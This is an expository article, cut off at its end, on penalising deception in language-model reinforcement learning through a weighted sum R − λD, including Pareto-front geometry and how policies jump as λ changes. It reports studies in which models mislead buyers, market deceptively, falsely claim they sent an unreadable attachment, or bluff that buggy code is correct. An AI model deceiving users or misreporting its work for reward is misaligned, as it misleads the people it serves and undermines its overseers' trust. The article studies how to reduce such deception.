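# Linear scalarization and non-convex tradeoffs between task reward and honesty

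## Task reward and honesty as two objectives in one score

Linear scalarization optimises several objectives at once by multiplying each by a weight and optimising the sum. Developers of language models can use it when they want a model to do its task well and tell the truth, but lying would help with the task. They subtract a weighted penalty for deception from the task reward, and the weight determines how much deception lowers the score.

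The training method is reinforcement learning, in which the model acts, a program or another model scores the result, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. An episode is one complete run, such as a conversation. A policy is the rule by which the model chooses its actions or answers. One policy earns different scores in different episodes because the rule may involve chance and because customers, tools and test cases vary. Training therefore aims to raise the average score, called the expected reward. Task reward, written R, is the expected score for doing the task, excluding honesty.

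### Cases in which deception pays

In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), one language model plays a seller who wants a buyer, played by another model, to visit a house. The seller knows that the house is small, has a garage and a basement but no backyard, and is in a noisy neighbourhood. It can tell the truth, lie or say nothing about each fact. A buyer who wants a quiet street may not visit after hearing about the noise, so a seller who hides it does better at the task. The default prompt contains no instruction to lie. Even so, Llama-3.1-70B left buyers much further from the truth after its developers trained it to follow instructions. Its score for misleading the buyer, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.20 to 0.67.

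Sales pressure has a similar effect when it is part of training. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, optimised models to win simulated customers and found that a 6.3% rise in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Explicit instructions to stay truthful did not prevent this.

An assistant that reports on its own work has a reason to report success, even when the task doesn't involve persuasion. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked agents working in simulated everyday applications to return a cabinet bought online and forward the return label to a friend, but the label attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user this. Another created a text file with the original filename, emailed it and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second agent got the higher task score. The rate of deception varied widely between models. Across the benchmark's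 tasks, each of which puts the agent under some pressure, the share of judged runs that contained deception ranged from none for Claude Opus 5 and 1.7% for GPT-6 Astra to 24.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) construct a setting where the reward can favor dishonesty. A model looks at a Python function and answers either CORRECT, or BUGGY with an input on which the function fails. A test can confirm a bug but can't confirm that a program is correct, so the reward gives a fixed amount b for every CORRECT answer, even when the program is buggy. An honest answer on a buggy program earns r only if the input exposes the bug. If this happens with probability p, honesty earns p·r on average, and bluffing by answering CORRECT earns more whenever b > p·r. One of their code models started with p = 0.735, so with r = b, honesty would have earned it about three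 quarters of what bluffing earned.

### The deception score

The penalty for deception depends on a deception score, D. A grader marks each episode from 0 (honest) to 1 (thoroughly deceptive), and D is the average mark. If the grader only answers yes or no, D is the deception rate, the share of episodes that contain deception. Asad, Obadinma and colleagues use a rate of this kind in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), as do Zhang and colleagues.

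Suppose the buyer comes away believing something untrue. The grader has to decide which of these happened:

- The seller made a false statement, knowing it to be false: "it's a peaceful, tranquil area".
- The seller left out something that the buyer needed, in a way that misleads. Asked whether the street is quiet, the seller praises the bakery five minutes away.
- The seller made an error without intent, for instance because the file on the house was wrong.

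Deception includes knowingly false statements and misleading omissions, but not honest errors, however harmful. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) adds a category of "pragmatic distortion" for claims that are true but misleadingly framed. These can be grouped with omissions, since the missing context misleads the listener.

Definitions of dishonesty differ on whether it requires intent. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) defines a lie as a statement that the speaker believes is false and intends the listener to accept. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) also requires a deliberate attempt to fabricate or conceal. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) leaves intent out of its definition because researchers have not settled whether it is useful to attribute intentions to language models. It still distinguishes deception from hallucination, which is producing falsehoods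 by mistake.

In practice, graders rely on evidence about what information the model had. Zhang and colleagues record when each piece of information became available to the agent. If a program fails at turn 5 of an episode, the agent can count as knowing about the failure from turn 6 onwards, and a report that hides it after that is deceptive. The agent can fail a task without being deceptive if it reports the failure faithfully. Asad and colleagues use a language model as the grader and give it the written reasoning that precedes the answer. Their rubric excludes ordinary errors, openly harmful behaviour that deceives nobody, and deceptive plans that the model being tested considers and rejects. The grader gives a 0 when the evidence is insufficient, so a rate computed this way will tend to miss some deception.

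The honesty score depends on the choice of grader. Abdulhai and colleagues describe a dialogue in which a charity worker never states a falsehood and never mentions the charity's weak points. A grader that checks utterances one at a time gave it a deception score of 0, but the donor was left with the false belief that the charity had already helped 100 children. Their preferred measure, belief misalignment, detects this because it compares the listener's beliefs with the facts before and after the conversation. It also agreed best with human judges (a correlation of 0.79, against 0.67 for the count of deceptive utterances). But it doesn't test for intent, so a seller who passed on a mistake in good faith would score badly. This matters little in an experiment where the seller's instructions contain the true facts, but it would matter in ordinary use.

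### The weighted sum

The objective that combines the two scores is

R − λD

where λ, the penalty weight, is zero or more. Training looks for the policy with the highest value of this expression. Textbooks usually write the weighted sum with positive weights that add up to 1, applied to objectives that one wants to increase. That amounts to the same thing: honesty enters as −D, and λ is the weight on honesty divided by the weight on the task. A λ of 3 corresponds to weights of 0.25 and 0.75.

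*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) describes the weighted sum as the most common technique of its kind, and *GraphAllocBench* (2026) puts its popularity down to simplicity. The main convenience is that it yields one number, which is what ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithms expect. There is also a technical reason, which Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, spell out. Standard algorithms rely on the total reward of an episode being a sum of rewards for its steps, and a weighted sum preserves that property. Write rₜ for the task reward at step t and dₜ for the deception mark at step t. Then

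R − λD = E[Σ rₜ] − λ·E[Σ dₜ] = E[Σ (rₜ − λdₜ)]

where E stands for the average over episodes. So a developer can subtract λdₜ from the reward at every step, hand the result to any standard algorithm and change nothing else. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same compatibility as a reason for the method's appeal. A grader who marks only whole episodes causes no trouble either, since the entire mark can go on the last step. Most other ways of combining two scores lose this property. Squaring D, for example, produces an objective that one cannot in general compute step by step and add up.

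λ is an exchange rate: it gives the amount of task reward that one full unit of deception must bring in to break even. It therefore means nothing apart from the scales of R and D. Multiply all task rewards by ten, and λ has to grow tenfold to have the same effect. In the dialogues that Abdulhai and colleagues collected, the average task reward was 0.53 for the house showing and 5.65 for a bargaining game. With λ = 1, a thoroughly deceptive episode would cost nearly twice the average reward in the first task and less than a fifth of it in the second.

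The scale of D is just as inconsistent, even when every measure runs from 0 to 1. On the house-showing dialogues, five measures of deception gave averages between 0.30 and 0.53. A developer who switches graders therefore changes the effective penalty without changing λ. For the same reason, a λ that worked in one experiment can't be used to predict the λ that another needs.

### Dominance and the Pareto front

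One can compare many policies without choosing a λ. A policy Pareto-dominates another if its task reward R is at least as high, its deception D is at least as low, and at least one of the two is strictly better. Someone who cares about both task reward and honesty has no reason to prefer the dominated policy, whatever weight they give each. The policies that no other policy dominates make up the Pareto front. If one policy on the front has more task reward than another, it also has more deception.

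The house-showing experiment supplies real cases. Abdulhai and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, in several ways. Training it to imitate a filtered set of dialogues gave a task reward of 0.52 and a belief misalignment of 0.25. A method called KTO, aimed at both objectives together, gave 0.41 and 0.29, which is worse on both counts, so the filtered imitation dominates it. Reinforcement learning aimed at low deception, with the widely used algorithm PPO, gave 0.40 and 0.11. Between that model and the filtered imitation there is no dominance either way: the PPO model gives up almost a quarter of the task reward and has less than half the deception. (These are averages with standard deviations of roughly 0.2, so the ranking is a loose one.)

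For the geometry it helps to have cleaner numbers. Take three policies for the house seller, with invented scores:

| Policy | Behaviour | Task reward R | Deception score D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H | honest | 0.50 | 0 |
| E | exaggerates mildly in every episode | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| L | fabricates in every episode | 1.00 | 1.00 |

One can read R as the share of buyers who come to the showing. Half come if the seller is honest, slightly more than half if the seller exaggerates, and all of them if the seller makes things up.

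In a plot with D on the horizontal axis and R on the vertical axis, better outcomes lie up and to the left. H is on the left edge, halfway up, and L is in the top right corner. E lies between them, only slightly higher than H. None of the three dominates another, because reward and deception both increase from H to E to L. If these are the only policies available, all three are on the Pareto front. Policies that choose among them at random are discussed later.

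E lies below the straight line from H to L. At D = 0.40, the line is at a height of 0.70 and E is at 0.60, so the front dips in the middle.

The literature has no settled word for this shape. A front that bulges up and to the left is a concave curve when reward is plotted against deception, but the region under it is a convex set. Minimising losses instead of maximising rewards flips the picture and swaps the two words. *Multi-Task Learning on Networks* (2021) therefore says the weighted sum works well on fronts that are "concave (convex in the case of minimization)". *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) minimises, and concave fronts cause the trouble there. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* maximises its weighted sum but also calls the troublesome part of the front concave.

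With reward on the vertical axis, we call a front convex if it bulges towards high reward and low deception, so that the outcomes on and below it form a convex set. A stretch of the front is non-convex if it lies below the straight line joining two other attainable outcomes. E is on such a stretch.

Pareto dominance gives no reason to discard E, and a developer might well want it. A seller who exaggerates a little but never invents a garage could be an acceptable compromise where full honesty loses too many buyers. Roijers and colleagues illustrate this with a mining company that can send its equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a site with both in smaller amounts. The owner may prefer the third site because it keeps both kinds of customer satisfied, even though it might not earn the most money at any pair of prices. The developer can adjust only λ, which raises the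 questions of which compromises between task reward and honesty some value of λ can produce, and whether the model's behaviour changes gradually as λ increases.

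## Which policies a weighted sum can select

Suppose the developer has a fixed list of policies, such as H, E and L, must use the same one in every conversation, and cannot choose between them at random. For a given penalty weight λ, each policy has a score, R − λD, and the developer selects the policy with the highest score. A policy is supported if it has the highest score, alone or tied, for at least one value of λ. It is unsupported if it is on the Pareto front but does not have the highest score for any λ. H and L are supported and E is unsupported, and the plot shows why.

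### Lines of equal score

All outcomes with the same score R − λD = c lie on the line R = c + λD, which has slope λ and meets the left edge of the plot at height c. A higher parallel line means a higher score. For a given λ, one can therefore slide a line of slope λ upwards, and the last attainable outcome it touches has the highest score. The textbook chapter *Multiobjective Optimization* describes the same procedure for objectives to be minimised, so there the line moves down and to the left.

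At λ = 0 the ruler is horizontal and touches L last. It becomes steeper as λ increases. At λ = 0.5 it lies along the line from H to L and touches both at once, and at any steeper angle it touches H last. E is below the line from H to L, so the ruler does not touch E last at any angle.

The last outcome the ruler touches is always on the upper edge of the convex hull, which is the set of all weighted averages of the attainable outcomes. For the three policies, the hull is a triangle with corners H, E and L, and its upper edge is the side from H to L.

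### Why E never wins

The scores at a few values of λ show the same thing in numbers:

| λ | H | E | L | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.00 | L |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | L |
| 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.60 | L |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | H and L tie |
| 0.667 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 | H |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.00 | H |

E beats H when 0.60 − 0.40λ > 0.50, so λ must be below 0.25. E beats L when 0.60 − 0.40λ > 1.00 − λ, so λ must be above 0.667. No value of λ meets both conditions, including values between grid points, so a finer grid of weights doesn't help.

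Each of the two limits is the task reward gained per unit of added deception. Going from H to E adds 0.10 of task reward and 0.40 of deception, a rate of 0.25. Going from E to L adds 0.40 of task reward and 0.60 of deception, a rate of 0.667. Deception has increasing returns here because the mild exaggerations bring in few extra buyers, while the fabrications bring in many. Any penalty low enough to make the first step worthwhile therefore makes the second step worthwhile too.

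The general proof takes a few lines. Let X be a policy on the list, and suppose that some mixture of two others, A and B, has the same deception as X and more task reward. That is, for some p between 0 and 1,

pD_A + (1 − p)D_B = D_X and pR_A + (1 − p)R_B > R_X

Write S for the score R − λD. The same mixture of the two scores is

pS_A + (1 − p)S_B = pR_A + (1 − p)R_B − λD_X > R_X − λD_X = S_X

A weighted average of two numbers can't be larger than both of them, so at least one of A and B scores higher than X. This holds for any λ, though which one beats X may depend on λ. The mixture is used only in the calculation, so it doesn't have to be a policy anyone can run.

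A mixture of 60% H and 40% L earns 0.10 more task reward than E at the same deception. The smallest margin by which E loses is also 0.10, at λ = 0.5. If mild exaggeration brought in 75% of buyers instead of 60%, E would lie above the line from H to L, and the weighted sum would select it for every λ between 0.417 and 0.625.

### When a suitable weight exists

The converse doesn't hold in general, but it does if the set of attainable outcomes is convex. Every outcome on the set's Pareto front then maximises some weighted sum. This follows from the supporting hyperplane theorem: through any boundary point of a convex set, one can draw a line that has the whole set on one side. (With more than two objectives, the line becomes a plane or hyperplane.) For an outcome on the Pareto front, one can choose a line that doesn't slope downwards, and its slope is the λ that selects the outcome.

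The theorem doesn't provide a line for E because a list of separate policies is not a convex set. The theorem still applies to the convex hull of the list. The supported policies are the ones on the Pareto front that also lie on the upper edge of the hull.

The theorem allows one of the two weights to be zero, which matters at the ends of the front. Suppose a seller has a continuous range of policies whose task reward is R = 0.50 + 0.50√D. Each additional bit of deception adds less reward than the one before, so the front is convex. For λ of at least 0.25, the weighted sum is highest at D = 1/(16λ²). Some λ selects each positive D up to 1, but no finite λ selects D = 0. The selected policy has a deception score of 0.0625 at λ = 1 and 0.0025 at λ = 5. The fully honest policy is on the Pareto front, but the only line that supports it is vertical, which means giving task reward no weight. H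 doesn't have this problem in the three-policy list, because the front leaves H at a finite slope.

At the other end, λ = 0 gives honesty no weight. Training could then return L even if another policy earned the same 1.00 with less deception. Any positive λ prevents this, since a dominated policy always scores lower than the policy that dominates it. Roijers and colleagues define the weighted sum with strictly positive weights, which excludes both cases.

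### From engineering design to reinforcement learning

This limit was familiar in engineering before anyone applied it to reinforcement learning. Das and Dennis (1997), in *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives*, called it well known that weighted sums find points in all parts of the front only if the front is convex. They gave a geometrical argument for this and explained a second difficulty, which affects even convex fronts. Each weight corresponds to a slope of the front, and evenly spaced slopes needn't belong to evenly spaced points. For the square-root seller, raising λ from 0.25 to 1 in steps of 0.25 gives deception scores of 1, 0.25, 0.11 and 0.06, so the first step covers three quarters of the range. A developer can fill that gap by trying more values of λ between 0.25 and 0.5, but no added value will select E.

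Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues (2008) argued in *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts* that a learning system should produce a set of policies that approximates the Pareto front, and that the usual weighted sum has fundamental limitations for this purpose. They also presented three test problems with known fronts, so that others could check which policies a method finds or misses.

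The best-known test problem from this line of work is Deep Sea Treasure. *gTLO* (Dornheim, 2022) traces it to the 2008 paper, while *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure Problem* (Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues, 2021) credits a longer paper that Vamplew's group published in 2011. A submarine starts in the top left corner of a grid and moves up, down, left or right, one cell at a time. Every move takes one unit of time, and the episode ends when the submarine reaches a treasure. The more valuable treasures are further away, so the submarine has to accept more time to earn more reward, just as the house seller has to accept more deception.

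The original version has ten treasures, all on the Pareto front. The nearest is worth 1 and takes one move to reach, and the furthest is worth 124 and takes 19. An intermediate treasure is worth 24 and takes 13. If each move subtracts w from the score, this treasure scores higher than the nearest one only when w is below 1.92, and higher than the furthest only when w is above 16.7. As with E, no value of w makes it the best choice, and the same is true of the other seven intermediate treasures.

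Dornheim tested this with a neural network that learns from images of the grid. He trained one network to handle many weights, drawing a weight for each episode from 100 evenly spaced values. In each of ten runs, the network found only the nearest and furthest treasures after 250,000 training steps. A method that sets minimum thresholds for the treasure instead of weights found 98% of the front on average.

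This confirms the geometry, but it can't show how common such fronts are, because a grid's designers choose its treasure values. Cassimon and colleagues note that the values differ between publications and that one group changed them to make the front convex. According to Dornheim, earlier tests of linear methods with deep networks used convex variants, where the problem can't appear.

Dornheim's other experiment is better evidence that the gap occurs in practice. It simulates deep drawing, in which a punch presses a flat piece of metal into a cup. The two objectives are an even wall thickness and low material use, and the shape of the front comes from the simulated physics. The weighted sum again found solutions only near the two ends of the front, even with four times as many training episodes as the threshold method.

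The missing policy can also be exactly the one that the user wants. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2020), in *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, describe a spaceship that has to deliver goods to another planet and return with the payment. For each leg of the trip it can take a slow and safe detour, a direct route with pirates, or a teleporter that fails more often than the pirates strike. The owner wants the fastest plan that succeeds more than 88% of the time. Among the nine fixed plans, that is to fly direct on the way out and take the detour on the way back:

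| Plan | Chance of success | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Teleporter out, detour back | 0.85 | 8.5 |
| Direct out, detour back | 0.90 | 14.5 |
| Detour both ways | 1.00 | 22 |

Let w be the success probability that the owner would give up to save one unit of time. The middle plan beats the teleporter plan only when w is below 0.0083 and beats the double detour only when w is above 0.0133. No value of w meets both conditions, so no weighted sum selects the middle plan, even though the owner's requirement is ordinary.

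### Two sets of policies worth keeping

Roijers and colleagues used the distinction to decide which of two sets of policies an algorithm should compute. If the user's preferences are a weighted sum with unknown weights, the algorithm must compute a set with at least one winning policy for every possible weighting, which they call a convex coverage set. For the house seller, this set consists of H and L. If we know only that the user prefers more of each objective, the algorithm may have to compute the whole Pareto front, or at least one policy for each outcome on it, so the house seller's set would also include E.

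The convex coverage set can also leave out some supported policies. If E had a task reward of exactly 0.70, it would lie on the line from H to L and tie with both at λ = 0.5. E would then be supported, but the set could omit it because H or L would still be optimal at every weight. A training run at λ = 0.5 could return any of the three.

Roijers and colleagues use "convex hull" to mean the set of policies that are optimal for some weight. They warn that this differs from the geometric meaning, in which the convex hull of a set of points includes everything inside its boundary. A statement that E is "not on the convex hull" uses their meaning, because E is a corner of the triangle that forms the geometric hull.

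### Preferences that really are linear

The main reply is that a weighted sum misses no policy that a person with linear preferences would want. Such a person values a policy at R − λD for some λ, and the proof shows that E is not the best choice at any λ, so they lose nothing if E is left out.

The mining company in Roijers and colleagues' example has preferences of this kind if it cares only about income, with the market prices of the minerals as the weights. A property company could have them too if deception had a fixed cost. Suppose each visit to the house is worth £1,000 to the company, and it pays compensation in proportion to the deception score. If a fully deceptive conversation costs £400 in compensation, L is the most profitable policy, and at £600 it is H. No amount of compensation makes E the most profitable, so a company that cares only about profit has no reason to look for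 it.

One can extend the reply with the reward hypothesis of Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, which says that all goals and purposes can be expressed as maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward. If that is right, there is always some single number to optimise, but it needn't be R − λD. A reward with no penalty for deception marks up to 0.5 and a heavy penalty above that would also be a single number, and it would favour E, whose episodes all have a mark of 0.40. The hypothesis therefore doesn't help defend this particular weighted sum. Roijers and colleagues add that converting several objectives into one reward can be infeasible or undesirable even where it is possible in principle.

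In *Why Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning?*, Roijers, Whiteson and colleagues argue that which policies to look for should depend on what is known about the user's utility, or how much the user values each outcome. By that standard, the weighted sum is the right tool when the developer already knows λ, the amount of task reward to deduct per unit of deception. Few developers know this. They are more likely to train with several values of λ, measure the task reward and deception of each resulting policy, and keep the one they like best. They may well have a preference that no λ expresses. Suppose a developer thinks that customers forgive exaggeration but will sue over an invented garage, so that the harm grows with the square of the deception score. If the developer values policies at R − 0.55D², H is worth 0.50, E 0.51 and L 0.45. This developer would choose E, but a search over λ will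 only find H or L.

The search results also don't show that any policies are missing. In Dornheim's treasure experiment, every policy that the weighted sum returned was on the Pareto front, so none of the individual results was wrong. A developer who sees only H and L can't tell whether mild exaggeration is impossible to train or the objective didn't select it, and may conclude that the task forces a choice between full honesty and wholesale fabrication.

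Roijers and colleagues point out that the missing policies matter only if the user's preferences may be nonlinear and the user also rules out policies that involve chance. The second condition has held so far because the developer had to use one policy from the list in every conversation. If the developer may use H in some conversations and L in others, the mixture used for calculation in the proof becomes a policy the developer can run.

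## Why the policy jumps as the penalty weight is tuned

Suppose the developer must still use one policy in every conversation and trains at several values of λ, and training always finds the best of H, E and L. L is best when λ is below 0.5 and H is best when λ is above it, so as λ passes 0.5, the deception score drops straight from 1 to 0 and the task reward falls by half.

The step comes at the switching weight λ*, the value at which two policies tie for best. For H and L,

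λ* = (R_L − R_H) / (D_L − D_H) = 0.50 / 1.00 = 0.5

Trying more values near 0.5 locates the switching weight more precisely but doesn't make the change any smaller. A run at 0.499 returns L and a run at 0.501 returns H.

Now replace E with a better compromise, B, which has the same deception score of 0.40 but brings in 80% of buyers instead of 60%. B lies above the line from H to L, so some values of λ select it:

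| λ | Best policy | Task reward R | Deception score D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| below 1/3 | L | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1/3 to 3/4 | B | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| above 3/4 | H | 0.50 | 0 |

As λ rises, the optimal policy switches from L to B at 0.20/0.60 = 1/3, and from B to H at 0.30/0.40 = 3/4. Deception now falls in two steps, and any λ between those values selects the compromise, B, so the developer can misjudge λ by quite a lot and still get it. With hundreds of policies along a front that bulges outwards, the steps would be so small that the change would look gradual.

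### Deception never rises with λ

In both cases the deception score only goes down as λ goes up, and this is true for any set of policies. Take two weights, λ₁ < λ₂, and let policy 1 be the best at λ₁ and policy 2 the best at λ₂. Then

R₁ − λ₁D₁ ≥ R₂ − λ₁D₂

R₂ − λ₂D₂ ≥ R₁ − λ₂D₁

Adding the two lines cancels the task rewards and leaves

(λ₂ − λ₁)(D₁ − D₂) ≥ 0

The first bracket is positive, so D₁ ≥ D₂. The first inequality then gives R₁ − R₂ ≥ λ₁(D₁ − D₂) ≥ 0, so neither D nor the task reward can rise as λ increases.

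The proof holds for a front of any shape, but it assumes that each run finds the best policy for its weight and that D is the same score that training penalises. If a real series of runs shows more deception at a higher λ, one of these assumptions has failed. For example, a run may have got stuck at a poor policy, or the developer may have measured deception with a different grader from the one used in training.

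### The best score has only a kink

Let V(λ) be the highest score R − λD that any policy reaches at weight λ. Plotted against λ, each policy's score is a straight line that starts at R and has slope −D. The line for H is flat at 0.50, and the line for L starts at 1.00 and has slope −1. The graph of V is the upper edge of all these lines.

The upper edge has no gaps, so V is continuous. V is also convex, which here means it gets flatter as λ increases, because once a steep line drops below a shallower one, it stays below. Wherever a single policy is best, the slope of V is −D for that policy.

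For the house seller, the best score V is 0.51 at λ = 0.49 and 0.50 at λ = 0.51, even though the seller goes from fabricating in every conversation to complete honesty. The switch loses 0.50 of task reward but removes a penalty of about 0.50, so the two nearly cancel. V therefore has only a kink at λ = 0.5, where its slope changes from −1 to 0. Since D is at most 1, V can never change by more than λ does, however much the behaviour changes.

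A developer who looks only at the combined score V across the runs can easily miss the switch. V falls from 0.60 at λ = 0.4 to 0.50 at λ = 0.6, a slope of −0.5, so the average deception score over that range is 0.5. But a seller with a deception score of 0.5 throughout would give the same two values of V, so it is safer to record R and D separately.

### Fronts of different shapes

With a list of three policies, every change is a step because there is nothing in between. The shape of the front makes more of a difference when the policies form a continuous range. Seoane and Solé (2013), in *A multiobjective optimization approach to statistical mechanics*, worked out what happens for each shape and compared the results with phase transitions in physics. In a first-order transition, such as the boiling of water, a property of the system jumps. In a second-order transition the property itself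 is continuous, but its rate of change is not. Seoane and Solé minimise two costs, which turns the plot over but leaves the conclusions the same. For the house seller they come out as follows:

| Shape of the front | Example | Deception of the best policy as λ rises |
| --- | --- | --- |
| smooth and convex | R = 0.50 + 0.50√D | stays at 1 until λ = 0.25, then falls gradually |
| convex with a sharp corner | a corner at B and a smooth curve on either side | falls gradually to 0.40, stays there for a range of λ, then falls gradually again |
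| straight | R = 0.50 + 0.50D | jumps from 1 to 0 at λ = 0.5, where all policies tie |
| non-convex | R = 0.50 + 0.50D² | jumps from 1 to 0 at λ = 0.5, where only the two ends tie |

The corner produces a plateau because the front's slope is larger just to the left of the corner than just to the right. A line of equal score with any slope between the two touches the front at the corner, so all those weights select the same policy. The end of a front can also produce a plateau. The square-root seller's front has a slope of 0.25 at its most deceptive end, so every λ below 0.25 returns D = 1. Seoane and Solé classify both cases as second-order transitions.

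The straight and the non-convex front give the same results at every weight except 0.5. At that weight, all policies on the straight front tie for the best score, while on the non-convex front only the two end policies do. Seoane and Solé's *Multiobjective Optimization and Phase Transitions* (2015) describes a straight front in a model of language that weighs the speaker's effort against the hearer's. On one side of the critical weight, the best language has a single word for everything, which is easy for the speaker, and on the other side it has a separate word for each object. At the critical weight, all languages without synonyms tie, including some whose word frequencies resemble those of real languages.

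The same paper applies the theory to networks. Nodes sit at equal distances around a circle, longer links cost more, and a good network has cheap links and a short average path between nodes. A genetic algorithm, which improves designs by imitating natural selection, traced out the front. The network that links every node to every other is at one end, and the cheapest network that still connects them all is at the other. The front has a dent in the middle and stops abruptly at the fully linked end. The weight in this example is a share between 0 and 1, so its values can't be compared with λ. At about 0.34 the best network jumps to a very different one, and the designs in the dent are not best at any weight. The fully linked network is best on one side of about 0.59, and on the other side the best network changes gradually, with no jump between them.

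Whether a jump occurs also depends on how one measures the objectives. *Phase transitions in Pareto optimal complex networks* (Seoane and Solé, 2015) studies three versions of the network problem that measure path length and cost in different ways. The choice of objectives determined whether there was a transition, and of which kind, while the need for a drastic rearrangement of links did not. The same can happen with a deception score. Suppose a new grader gives E's mild exaggerations a mark of 0.10 instead of 0.40. The seller behaves as before and still brings in 60% of buyers, but E now lies above the line from H to L. E is then the best policy for every λ between 0.44 and 1, and the single jump becomes two steps.

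Seoane and Solé also describe hysteresis, in which the point of change depends on the direction of the search. A design can be a local optimum, better than all similar designs, at weights where a very different design is better still. A search that moves in small steps then stays at the local optimum. For example, a seller on the non-convex front R = 0.50 + 0.50D² might be able to change D, its deception score, only a little at a time. The overall score changes with D at a rate of D − λ. Starting from L, where D = 1, a little less deception lowers the overall score until λ passes 1, so the seller keeps fabricating up to twice the switching weight. Starting from H, a little more deception lowers the overall score at any positive λ, so the seller stays honest however small the penalty becomes. A developer who starts each run with the model from the previous run could therefore find a different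 switching weight when raising λ than when lowering it.

### Small changes in the reward near a tie

Besides tuning the penalty weight, developers change the reward by retraining reward models, revising graders and adding bonuses. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) analyses how any small change to the reward can affect the best policy. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or part of a word). The value of an action is the total reward that follows if the model takes it and then continues in the best possible way. Later rewards count for less, because each further step multiplies them by a factor γ, which is below 1.

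If no single reward changes by more than ε, then no value changes by more than ε/(1 − γ). Values are therefore continuous in the reward, which is the step-by-step counterpart of the continuity of V. The best policy is also continuous if every state has exactly one best action, both under the current reward and under all similar rewards. Because a language model has a finite vocabulary, this means that a small enough change in the reward doesn't change the best policy at all.

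The policy can jump when two or more actions tie for best. Xu's proof adds a small amount ε to the value of one tied action and works backwards to a reward function that would produce the new values. That reward function differs from the old one by at most ε(1 + γ), so the change can be arbitrarily small, but it makes the favoured action the only best one. A policy that used to take another tied action switches completely. Choosing at random among the tied actions doesn't prevent the jump. If the policy chose each of m tied actions equally often, (m − 1)/m of the probability moves to the favoured action, which is at least half.

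When two policies nearly tie, a small change can switch which one is best. At λ = 0.49, L leads H by 0.01, so a revised reward model that lowered L's average task reward by 0.02 would make H the best policy even if λ stayed the same.

Xu argues that ties are common in language because many continuations of a text are equally good. Most of these ties have little to do with honesty. Two wordings of the same true answer may tie, and a tiny change in the reward may settle which one the model uses, but no value of λ separates them because both have a deception score of 0. λ breaks the tie between H and L because their deception scores differ. The theorem shows that some tiny change will flip a tied policy, but not how often the changes developers actually make will do so.

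Developers can use this effect. One of Xu's examples is a small bonus for answers in a required format, which breaks the tie among equally correct answers and can make a model adopt the format abruptly. Xu also proves that rewarding the policy for randomness makes it respond continuously again, but reduces the reward somewhat.

### A weight high enough for honesty

A developer who wants complete honesty can set λ above the last jump. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2021) proves that such a weight exists if the problem has finitely many states and actions and if at least one policy fully meets the ethical objective. At that weight, every optimal policy is ethical and earns as much task reward as an ethical policy can.

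The proof works by elimination. As the weight increases, an unethical policy loses ground to an ethical one, and at some weight it falls behind. There are only finitely many policies that don't involve chance, so one of the unethical ones is the last to fall behind, and any weight above that point will do. In the house example H is the only honest policy, and the threshold is the largest value of

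(R_X − R_H) / D_X

among the dishonest policies X. E gives 0.25 and L gives 0.5, so the threshold is 0.5. With B in place of E it rises to 0.75. A good compromise makes complete honesty harder to enforce, because the penalty has to outweigh the attraction of the compromise as well.

To calculate the threshold, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues first compute the policies that are best for some weight, which Roijers and colleagues call the convex hull. They then pick out the ethical ones and solve for the weight at which these beat all the others. Their example is a small grid game in which rubbish blocks an agent's path. The agent earns 20 for reaching its goal and loses 1 for every other step. On the ethical side it loses 10 for throwing the rubbish at another agent and gains 10 for putting it in the bin. Later rewards count for less, which is why the totals are smaller:

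| Behaviour | Task value | Ethical value | Weights for which it is best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| throws the rubbish at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 to 0.24 |
| doesn't throw it at the other agent, but doesn't use the bin | 2.27 | 0 | 0.24 to 0.70 |
| puts it in the bin | 0.59 | 2.40 | above 0.70 |

A weight of 0.71 is therefore enough, and an agent trained in the redesigned environment learned to use the bin. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to several moral values at once, with a self-driving car as the example.

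The condition that the problem is finite matters. No finite λ makes the square-root seller fully honest, because the threshold expression, 0.50/√D, grows without limit as D approaches 0. The calculation also requires a list of the policies on the convex hull. This is feasible for a grid game, but a language model developer has no such list and can only estimate the threshold from training runs.

The theorem is also about optimal policies, and training may not find one. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) restates the result and tests a weighted penalty in a small version of Pac-Man, where eating a ghost earns extra points but breaks a rule. After 9,000 training games, the penalty had reduced the average number of ghosts eaten per game from 0.851 to 0.142. When a separate program also blocked forbidden moves during play, the same agent ate an average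 of 0.001 ghosts per game, and its average score rose from 434 to 448. Since a policy with fewer violations and a higher score was possible, the learned policy was not optimal at any positive weight. A second method, which puts the rule strictly before the score, gave the same numbers, so the weighted sum probably did not cause the agent's failure to learn an optimal policy.

### Mistakes by the grader

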